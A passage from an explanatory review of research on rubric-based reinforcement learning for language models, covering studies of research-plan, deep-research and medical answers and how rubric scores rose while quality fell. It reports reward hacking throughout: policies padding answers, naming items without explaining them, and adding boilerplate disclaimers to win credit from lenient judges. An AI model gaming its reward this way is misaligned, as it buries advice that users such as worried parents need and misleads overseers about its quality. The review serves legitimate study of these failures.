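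The researchers switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it had stopped improving results and slowed training. In a comparison from step 650 to step 1,300, the run without it averaged 61.2 across four benchmarks and the run with it averaged 60.6, so the gains over that period came mainly from the rubrics. But rubric rewards alone were evidently not enough to keep long answers well sourced. Citation quality later fell in the main run, and the researchers turned the citation reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000.

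One printed answer shows problems that the scores can miss. The question is how a particular variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease. According to the context, a variant can make a protein lose its function, give it a toxic new function or interfere with the normal copy. The response has seven sections, but the mechanism it favours, a toxic gain of function, first appears in the third, and the formal verdict comes in the sixth. Three sections state that the retrieved sources contain no direct laboratory measurements of this variant. A geneticist may want much of the evidence, but the late verdict is a case of answer dilution and the repetition is padding. Training may not be the cause, since there is no answer from the untrained model to compare. Another printed answer, about company reports on social responsibility, opens with a section titled "Short answer".

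### Comparisons with fixed rubrics

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric by training an earlier version of the fine-tuned model for 500 steps with each. The model's average score over four benchmarks was 54.7 before this training. It rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote from memory, and 56.7 with rubrics based on a search.

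Almost all of the improvement came from ScholarQA-CS2. Scores on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions from many fields, fell from 68.6 to between 65.0 and 66.9 in all three runs, with the largest drop under the general rubric. That rubric called for covering content "as comprehensively as possible" and for thorough discussion in every section, but also for focus. It may have encouraged text that the benchmark's more specific criteria did not reward, but the comparison includes no answer lengths to confirm this.

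In a longer comparison, evolving rubrics beat fixed search-based ones by up to 2 points on benchmarks, and the gap widened over 2,500 steps. The researchers don't report answer lengths or relevance scores for the two runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether evolving rubrics reduced padding.

A higher training reward was not a reliable sign of better answers either. A run that started from Qwen3-8B without the fine-tuning earned more reward than the main setup but did much worse on the benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the policy may have learned preferences peculiar to GPT-4.1-mini, and that a judge may choose between answers on superficial features when all of them are poor.

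The method also worked without a stronger judge. When Qwen3-8B wrote and applied the criteria, the benchmark average rose from 53.9 to 58.3 in 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 when the GPT models did this work.

### Research plans with a word limit

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, also trained a policy without a stronger judge. The policy had to write a research plan from a stated goal and its constraints. Llama 4 Maverick generated research goals from published papers, each with a reference solution and 15 criteria that a good plan should meet. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the best goal from each paper and cut its rubric to ten items.

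The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the training judge was a frozen copy of the same model. The judge was given the rubric and the reference solution, which made grading a plan easier than writing one. Because the judge was frozen, training could not make it more lenient, which did happen when Dash and colleagues let a policy judge its own answers.

The judge first listed a plan's weaknesses. Then, for each rubric item, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated. The item counted as met only if that part violated none of them. One guideline required detailed, fully specified steps and another required a convincing rationale, and both encourage longer plans. A third required plans to use money and effort efficiently and avoid needless complexity.

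In early experiments, training made the plans much longer, though Goel and colleagues don't report by how much. They attribute the growth to wider rubric coverage and the judge's bias toward long text. Their solution was a limit of 750 words on the plan itself:

$$r = \frac{\text{rubric items met}}{\text{all rubric items}} - \mathbf{1}\{\text{over 750 words or missing tags}\}.$$

The last term is 1 if the plan exceeds the word limit or lacks the required tags around it, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets all ten items in 800 words therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as a short plan that meets none. Going over the limit never increases the reward, but a plan of 740 words is penalized no more than one of 400.

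### What the experts preferred

For the human comparison, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals from recent conference papers. Three experts assessed each goal, with 45 minutes allotted per assessment, or 225 hours in total. They rated both plans before seeing the rubric. After a pilot in which one annotator used a language model, the researchers added hidden instructions to the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted them into a chatbot.

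The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of assessments, with a margin of 5.3 points. When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. It averaged 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model. The experts' judgments are much stronger evidence of improvement than another rubric score, because they knew the subject and had not yet seen the criteria used in training.

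The experts preferred the trained plans in 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements, 72.5% on soundness and 73.4% on likely research outcomes, but in only 43.7% on how clear the plan was to carry out and 36.4% on feasibility. The guidelines define the more feasible plan as the one with fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity, so this criterion comes close to measuring padding directly. Their example of an unnecessary step is testing whether the model can add large numbers in a study of theorem proving.

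Training therefore seems to have added both useful content and padding, and the experts thought the useful content mattered more. Padding in a research plan takes time to read, and it may also lead someone to run unnecessary experiments.

The word limit makes these results easier to trust, but it doesn't ensure that the compared plans were similar in length. More than 99% of the untrained model's plans already followed the required format, so nearly all the plans had the same upper limit. Neither the main text nor the appendices with further results give average plan lengths. If untrained plans averaged 500 words and trained ones 740, both averages would be within the limit, and part of the experts' preference could still be due to length.

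### Padding within the limit

Padding grew despite the limit. The training judge's scores rose throughout the run, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, which had no part in the reward. Sample plans from late in training contained more "superfluous details", which Goel and colleagues think may have fooled the training judge. Claude's ratings of the plans' cost and effort efficiency also fell, while the training judge's rose. The researchers used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts never rated the later plans.

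In a separate set of comparisons, language models judged plans using the instructions written for the experts, without the rubric for each goal. The results of this rubric-free judging depended heavily on the judge. The table compares Claude's average rubric scores with the share of trained plans that each judge preferred. All figures are percentages, and each row uses a model trained on that type of goal.

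| Type of research goal | Claude's rubric score, before and after training | Claude prefers trained | GPT-5 prefers trained | Gemini 2.5 Pro prefers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 23.2 → 30.2 | 51.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| New preprints in eight fields | 24.1 → 27.9 | 29.3 | 55.9 | 64.8 |
| Medicine | 38.8 → 43.5 | 28.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 |

For both the medical plans and the preprints, Claude gave the trained model a higher rubric score but preferred the untrained model's plan in most direct comparisons.

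Claude's preferences deserve less weight than the other judges', at least for machine learning, because it agreed with the experts' majority verdict in only 50.0% of cases, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5 and 73.9% for Gemini. No experts compared the medical plans, so it is unclear which judge was right about them.

Experiments with a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, suggest that the tailored rubrics encouraged more complicated plans. The same three judges compared a model trained with both the tailored rubrics and the general guidelines to one trained with the guidelines alone. The model trained with both won 88.0% of comparisons on meeting requirements, but only 16.2% on feasibility. It also won only 28.6% of feasibility comparisons against a model trained on the tailored rubrics alone, even though its reward included the guideline on efficiency. The researchers trained the model with both for 200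 steps and the other two for 100, so longer training may explain part of the difference. Still, including efficiency in the reward had little effect because the judge could not recognise it.

### Rubrics built from preferences or evidence

Researchers can bring human judgement into training earlier by learning the criteria from it. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of reports on more than 5,000 questions. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree judged which report in each pair was better, by a majority vote of three or more. The researchers then trained a model to write a rubric for each question. A rubric earned +1 if it gave the preferred report a higher score and −1 if it did not. The reward also included a language model's rating of the rubric's quality, which covered how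 comprehensively the rubric addressed the question.

This ties the criteria to people's actual choices, but it can also carry over their bias toward length. If the experts tended to choose the longer report, a rubric that rewards more coverage would earn +1 as often as one that identifies better reasoning. The data may also contain few cases where experts clearly rejected a padded report. Before the experts saw the reports, reviewers and a language model removed those with obvious errors or "superficial aggregation without coherent reasoning", and kept only the best two for each question. This filtering generally makes the remaining choices harder and more informative, but it probably also removed many padded reports.

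In this study, people voted on the reports used to learn the rubrics. Lv and colleagues evaluated the agents trained with those rubrics on DeepResearch Bench, which uses language-model judges. The votes are therefore evidence about the quality of the rubrics, but they do not show that people would prefer the trained agents' reports.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to match the rubric to the user's question. When a model writes criteria for an existing question, it may add things the user never wanted, and a policy then earns reward for including them. Their method instead starts with a topic and divides it into smaller questions that retrieved documents can answer. A language model uses this material to write both the main question and its rubric. Another model checks that the two have the same scope and that no criteria are redundant, which should keep an answer from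 earning credit twice for the same point.

The closer match should remove one incentive to pad answers. But the method achieves it partly by writing broad questions that call for everything in the rubric, so long answers are often appropriate during training. A policy trained on such questions could still write too much when a user asks a narrow one. Testing this would require comparing answer lengths on narrow questions after training with each kind of rubric.

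## Medical and science answers in Scale AI's 2026 study

Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* on 12 May 2026. It gives detailed figures on the length of medical and science answers. In the four main training runs, answers ended up between 1.6 and 4.1 times as long as before. No human readers judged the answers, so the study offers weaker evidence of quality than Goel and colleagues, who had experts compare research plans but didn't report how long the plans were.

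The study separates two ways a rubric score can rise without better answers. The training judge may credit an answer for criteria it does not meet. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something that matters, such as whether the rest of the answer is true or worth reading. A better judge should make fewer grading errors, but the rubric would still have the same gaps.

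### Four runs and two training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and made five passes through the prompts. The reward was additive, with a small KL penalty, and no answer could exceed 2,000 tokens.

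The rubrics came from a public collection of about 110,000 that Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *RubricHub* (2026). Language models wrote them in three stages. First, several models each drafted criteria from the prompt and a sample answer. These drafts were then merged. Finally, a model examined two excellent answers and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional, without removing any existing criteria. The medical rubrics averaged more than 30 criteria.

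Li and colleagues used only positive weights because their judge graded penalty items poorly. An answer therefore earns points on an absence-based criterion in this collection by avoiding a fault. When they included penalties in training, the HealthBench score was 63.2, compared with 66.2 without them. In their own training runs, Li and colleagues also reduced the reward for overly long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues list no length penalty among their settings.

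The Scale AI team checked the training judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the reward. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its errors were mostly too lenient. In science, 19.8% of all its verdicts gave credit where the panel did not, and 4.4% withheld credit where the panel gave it.

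### Credit for criteria that answers did not meet

The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 25 steps and graded its answers to 300 test prompts. They then asked what share of the newly earned credit was wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w \, N J}{\sum w \, N}.$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The sums run over all criteria and test prompts.

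The table shows this rate alongside the growth in answer length. The last column gives the change in an overall rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, by a judge that was not given a rubric.

| Run | Final length relative to the untrained model | New credit that the panel rejected | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
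| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

In both fields, training with the weak judge led to longer answers, more unearned credit and a larger fall in quality. Its mistakes suggest why. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits across the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on topic but did not make the required point.

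In all three situations, a brief mention can be enough to earn credit. With a lenient judge, a policy can therefore gain reward by mentioning many subjects without explaining any of them. This would explain the extra growth under GPT-4o-mini, which made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B. However, the researchers did not test the link directly, and the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both judges.

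Science answers grew less with the weak judge than medical answers did with the strong judge, but the science answers' overall rating fell further. The drop in rating therefore seems to depend on what the policy added as well as how much, though four runs on two different sets of questions can't confirm this.

With the weak judge, medical answers might have grown even more without the 2,000-token limit. They averaged 2,086 characters before training and grew to 4.1 times that length, or about 8,600 characters. That is close to what 2,000 tokens of English usually hold, so many answers had probably reached the limit.

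The two medical runs also differed on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 21.4%. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, even though the training judge's scores kept rising. The paper describes this as a loss of 25% of the earlier gain, but the printed scores give about 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

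Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They give the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then compare the average log-probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write answers that fit the rubric without being given it. In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

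But this measure follows the rubric score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it can't detect faults that the rubric omits. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training. By then, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

### Opposite verdicts with and without the rubric

The medical run with the strong judge is the best test of the rubric itself, because grading errors were less common there. Answers in that run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The panel compared the final model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without.

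Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties, the trained model won when judges had the rubric and lost when they didn't. The reverse happened on 8.

The rubric-free judges read each pair in both orders and rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table gives the average ratings. Its last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the exercise on HealthBench questions.

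| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The gain in completeness suggests that some of the new text covered points a good answer needs. All three judges still rated the answers worse overall, and concision fell by far the most. GPT-5.4 rated the untrained model's answer better on 73.0% of prompts, Gemini on 72.4% and Claude on 68.0%.

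Science answers fared better. With the strong judge, their length grew by a factor of only 1.6, and the trained model won 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons against the untrained one, though it still lost more often than it won.

### What the rubrics paid for

A language model sorted all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, while 1.1% was unsorted. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

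The next table breaks down the total gain of 13.5 points by category. The last column is each category's weight multiplied by its change, which gives the number of points that category contributed.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
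| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Absence of something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, increased the most. They carry only 8.4% of the rubric weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the gain. A policy can learn one such sentence and add it to almost any medical answer.

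The rubric-free safety rating fell slightly, even though judges were instructed to mark down missing warnings. If these disclaimers had made the answers safer, the rating should have risen. New mistakes elsewhere in the answers may have cancelled a real benefit, but the simpler reading is that many of the disclaimers were padding.

Nearly half of the gain came from specific statements, which are harder to dismiss. For example, one criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. General filler can't meet that criterion. However, language models chose the criteria, so the reader may not have needed that fact.

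Another result helps explain why the policy kept adding material. When the researchers gave the untrained model the rubric and asked it to follow the criteria, the panel scored its medical answers at 0.75, against 0.25 without the rubric. Part of the difference arises because the criteria contain many of the required facts. But a policy that can't see the rubric also has to guess which points it lists. An additive reward increases with each correct guess and doesn't decrease for a wrong one unless another criterion forbids it, so making more guesses is a sensible strategy.

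### Following the same prompts through training

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training to see whether longer answers received more credit or contained more errors. Pooling all prompts would have been misleading because answers to hard questions tend to meet fewer criteria and contain more mistakes. Across prompts, high rubric scores therefore go with few errors, even if training raises both scores and errors.

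An answer to an easy question might meet 60% of the rubric with one error, and later meet 70% with two. An answer to a hard question might go from 20% with five errors to 30% with six. On both questions, more credit comes with more errors. When the four answers are pooled, however, those with more credit tend to have fewer errors, because they come from the easy question. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

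The remedy is to subtract each prompt's own average:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i,$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement, such as length, for prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the prompt's average over all checkpoints. What remains is the change during training. The table gives correlations between these adjusted values, from eight checkpoints. The figures for length cover 500 prompts and those for claims cover 200.

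| Criteria met | Answer length | Number of claims | Number of false claims | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | +0.525 | +0.439 | +0.204 | −0.008 |
| Absence-based | −0.005 | +0.004 | −0.078 | −0.122 |

As answers met more presence-based criteria, they became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the added claims don't seem to have been less accurate than the rest of the answer. But a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements about their health.

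Subtracting each prompt's average does not remove trends over training, and any two quantities that rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. Length and presence-based credit both rose steeply, so part of the +0.525 must reflect this shared trend. Absence-based credit barely changed over the run, so it had little variation that could correlate with length. Subtracting each checkpoint's average as well would show whether the prompts whose answers had grown most by a given checkpoint had also gained the most credit. The paper doesn't report this, and Mahmoud and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish a cause.

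The study also doesn't fully explain its claim counts. The main text refers readers to an appendix for the full method of extracting claims, but the appendix explains only the correlations. Readers can't tell which model split the answers into claims, how it labeled claims as false, or whether anyone checked the labels.

### Milder effects on HealthBench

The same trained model wrote shorter answers to HealthBench questions. With training, their length grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, a factor of 1.7, and the overall rubric-free rating fell by only 0.24. Among the 718 comparisons where neither kind of judging ended in a tie, the rubric-free judges preferred the trained model in 311, or 43%. For presence-based criteria, the correlations had the same signs but were weaker, at +0.166 with the number of claims and +0.071 with the number of false claims.

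Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria 22.5%. This balance may explain the weaker correlations, which depend on the rubric. It can't explain the shorter answers or the smaller fall in rating, because neither training nor the rubric-free judges used HealthBench's rubrics. More likely, the behavior the policy learned in training transferred only partly to questions unlike the training questions. The smaller fall in quality is also consistent with harm increasing with the amount of added text, but the questions differ in too many other ways to prove this.

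### What the judging prompt asked for

The judges worked without a rubric, but their instructions were not neutral. They were told to rate concision before giving an overall rating, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. Most patients would probably agree with that last rule, but it describes almost exactly the difference between the trained and untrained answers. The 78.4% is therefore partly a result of the standard the researchers chose.

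The scale for factual correctness also favours short answers. It gives 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. The score depends only on the number of errors, so an answer that doubles in length with the same accuracy loses points. A fall of 0.85 corresponds to roughly one more error per answer. The lower factual rating is therefore compatible with the flat error rate in the claim counts.

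Without the instruction on concision, the judges would probably not have marked the long answers down just for being long. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was 0.002 for GPT-5.4 and 0.003 for Claude Opus 4.6, both of which were on the Scale AI panel.

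Other judges do have a preference about length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired each of 50 answers with a longer version that deserved only a tie. The longer versions were about 2.8 times the length of the originals, which matches the growth in the strong-judge medical run. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter one. Four of the five judges also strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. These models are older than those on the panel, but neither audit found a strong built-in bias against long answers, which leaves the wording of the prompt as the main worry.

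A follow-up study, *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much the wording of the judge's prompt can affect results. It used the Scale AI study's untrained model, rubric collection and rubric-free prompt, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It also judged some of its models with a second prompt, from earlier work by Rezaei and colleagues. One of these models wrote medical answers averaging 6,748 characters, 2.8 times the untrained model's length. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the Scale AI prompt and 88.6% under the second.

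The answers were the same, so the change in instructions alone reversed the verdict. But that model had been trained with a reward that discouraged unnecessary and false statements, so its answers were probably better than those from ordinary rubric training. Ryu and colleagues did not use the second prompt on the ordinary rubric-trained models, because those had already done so badly under the first. Nobody yet knows whether the 78.4% would hold under a different prompt.

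Judges given the Scale AI prompt can still prefer a longer answer when the added text is accurate and to the point. Ryu and colleagues trained another model whose medical answers, at 3,533 characters, were 45% longer than the untrained model's, and it won 68.0% of comparisons under that prompt.

### Missing comparisons

The study has no length-matched comparison. A simple test would ask the untrained model for answers of about 5,800 characters and judge those too. If they also scored about a point lower overall, length itself would be the main problem. If the drop were much smaller, rubric training must have made the content worse in some other way.

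Each run used a single random seed because a run took about a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, so the exact figures could shift in a repeat. The direction of the results is more reliable, since it was the same in all four runs and Ryu and colleagues found the same direction with a different training judge. Their standard rubric reward lengthened medical answers from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and the trained model won only 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons. In science, answers grew by a factor of 1.7 and the model won 38.6%, close to the 37.6% in the Scale AI study.

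Mahmoud and colleagues had medical and science experts mark whether answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo met individual criteria, giving about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The experts did not compare answers. The researchers then measured how well each judge matched the experts, using the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5.

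By the experts' standard, the strong training judge was about as accurate as the panel that checked it. Some of the new credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been deserved, so those runs may contain less judge error than the table of runs suggests. This strengthens the case against the rubrics, because answers still got worse in the rubric-free ratings even though the training judge was about as good as the best available. But the experts never said which complete answer they would rather give a patient, and the main conclusion depends on that judgement.

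### Changing the rubric and changing the reward

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are at fault because they specify in detail what to include but contain little about what to avoid. They suggest three ways to test this: changing the weights of different kinds of criteria, adding criteria against particular faults, and updating the rubrics during training. Ryu and colleagues tried versions of all three on medical prompts.

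None of the three changes solved the problem. With more weight on absence-based criteria, answers still averaged 9,106 characters, and the trained model won 8.5% of comparisons instead of 3.1%. On HealthBench, its win rate was slightly lower than with the ordinary weights. The second version added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. Average length fell only to 8,457 characters, and the win rate rose only to 4.3%. The third version added criteria at every training step, after comparing the policy's current answers with the untrained model's. It had the highest win rate of the three, at only 10.6%, and its answers averaged 8,736 characters.

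These results suggest that the balance of weight is not the whole problem. The existing absence-based criteria may forbid the wrong things, since a rule against inventing eligibility criteria does not discourage repetition. A single yes-or-no judgment on whether a whole answer is necessary also gives the policy no reward for removing only half of its padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to summing separate criteria.

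What worked better was to measure padding sentence by sentence. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into units of about one sentence. A judge decides which of them contribute to the rubric and which are factually correct, and units that repeat a point share the credit for it. Precision, $P$, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines it with rubric coverage, $R$:

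$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

A larger $\beta$ gives coverage more influence. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with coverage of 0.40 in which a quarter of the sentences are useful gets a reward of 0.31. If the policy halves the number of sentences by deleting only useless ones, precision doubles and the reward rises to 0.44. Under an additive reward, the same deletion would not raise the reward.

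The model trained with $\beta = 1.25$ covered 35.8% of the medical rubrics, compared with 35.7% under the ordinary reward, and its answers were less than half as long. More than half of the text under the ordinary reward was therefore unnecessary for satisfying the rubric. This is the strongest evidence that much of the growth was padding, because it does not depend on a preference for short answers.

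In one printed example, someone asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model trained with the ordinary reward gives a reasonable reply, signs off as "Qwen", and then starts again under a new heading. It repeats the explanation, signs off again and begins another list of drugs. In total, it recommends cetirizine, a common allergy medicine, in four places. The model trained for precision covers similar ground once, though its answer is still long for such a simple question.

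## Clinical answers in the ProRubric study

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which appeared in September 2026, also examines why answers get worse as rubric scores rise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to rubrics that leave out important faults, while the new study attributes it to the step that adds up the criteria and proposes a different reward called ProRubric. To test this explanation, the researchers kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts combine into a reward. They trained with three random seeds for each main reward and included a run with shorter answers, neither of which the earlier study had done.

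### Coverage up, appropriateness down

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, the machine-written collection that the Scale AI team also used. Most rubrics had 20 to 30 criteria. The training judge, a model from ByteDance's Doubao family, gave a yes or no for each criterion.

The reward already included a mild length penalty. An answer lost credit once it passed 4,096 tokens, and the loss grew to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. But 4,096 tokens of English is around 17,000 characters, so the penalty affected only very long answers.

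After training, the models answered HealthBench questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's full physician-written rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the benchmark reuses across many conversations. These include making an emergency referral clear, asking for missing information and admitting uncertainty. Only about two apply to a typical question, so an answer can't make up for failing one by passing many others. Training used neither the full rubrics nor the consensus criteria.

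Training with the additive reward almost quadrupled average answer length, from 3,000 to 11,700 characters, but coverage rose only from 26.6 to 32.1 on a scale of 100. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, meaning the answers met about half as much of what the physicians considered essential.

Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the runs, scored on 300 questions, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. By step 50 the policy had trained on at most 3,200 prompts.

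Two other results support this. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, the trained model's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6. The loss was small and almost disappeared with the larger Qwen3-8B, but it gives no sign that the longer answers came with more medical knowledge. The researchers also had two models judge 300 pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Among pairs where the order of the answers didn't change the judge's verdict, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 65.7% of cases and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 93.6%. Both judges had instructions to consider unnecessary verbosity, so part of that preference may reflect length alone.

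### A long answer to a five-word question

One user in the benchmark writes only "My baby has a fever." The model trained with the additive reward replied with 10,890 characters, or about 1,800 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged that the answer failed both physician-written criteria for this question.

The first requires a referral that is urgent enough without unduly alarming the parent, and not so wordy or indirect that it distracts them from seeking care. The second requires the answer either to ask for the missing facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, such as the baby's age, or to give advice for each likely situation. Age matters because fever is far more dangerous in a newborn than in a toddler. A good reply could do all this in a short paragraph.

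This is a clear example of answer dilution. A parent deciding whether to leave for the hospital with a sick child has to find the advice in an answer that takes seven or eight minutes to read. An additive reward gives the same credit for this advice wherever it appears in the answer.

The ProRubric model answered the same question in 5,277 characters and passed both criteria, though that is still long for a worried parent. The researchers chose this case as one of the clearest, and note that the clearest cases are the shortest prompts. It therefore illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how common it is.

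The first criterion also matters for the paper's later argument about length, because it explicitly penalises wordy referrals. For at least some questions, the appropriateness score therefore measures length directly.

### What the reward paid for before training

To test whether the incentive to write this way existed from the start, the researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 training prompts, edited them in fixed ways and measured how the reward changed.

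Naming a rubric item without explaining it raised the additive reward by an average of 7.3 points out of 100 (95% interval 5.9 to 8.7), and changed the reward on all but 37 of the 300 prompts. Deleting the sentence with the answer's key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase that kept the content. A policy that dropped the key advice and named one extra item would therefore gain much more reward than it lost.

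One of the training rubrics helps explain these numbers. It is used to grade answers to a user who has been in a car accident and asks what could be causing pain in the neck and abdomen. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing concrete warning signs carries a weight of 10 (4.3% of the total), and stating that the pain began after a car accident, which the user has just said, carries a weight of 8 (3.4%). Because the weight is spread over so many criteria, no single piece of advice adds much to the score.

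The average criterion in a rubric of 30 is worth about 3.3 points, so a gain of 7.3 points for naming one item is surprisingly large. One mention may have met several overlapping criteria. The researchers classed 11.3% of the criteria as duplicates. The judge may also have been lenient, although it was told to pass a criterion only when the answer met every requirement.

*MetaRubric* (2026), a later paper on medical training, calls the second possibility "Vacuous Credit", meaning a high score for a criterion when the answer lacks the information or action it requires. Its remedy includes making the judge check for the required content and revising the criteria and their weights during training. The resulting models did better than those trained with fixed rubrics. However, a stricter judge would not remove all of the 7.3 points, because a bare mention of whiplash satisfies any criterion that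 requires only a mention.

Naming items also made the answers more repetitive. The share that passed a separate check for redundancy fell by 17 points.

### Grouping criteria that must hold together

ProRubric tries to stop a policy from making up for missing advice with cheap extras. Before training starts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each checklist into two to five groups, called dimensions, and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description usually includes a failure clause, which lists faults that sink the whole dimension. In the notation of the additive formula, the reward is

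$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k\, d_k}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad d_k = (1-f_k)\prod_{j \in G_k} c_j, \qquad W_k = \sum_{j \in G_k} |w_j|.$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $f_k$ is 1 if the failure clause applies. Because the criteria are multiplied, missing one makes the dimension's score $d_k$ zero. The product expresses the rule, but in practice the judge reads the description and returns a single verdict for the dimension.

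The car accident rubric becomes four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Some of the ways to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Does not urge immediate medical evaluation, or omits the advice not to eat or drink |
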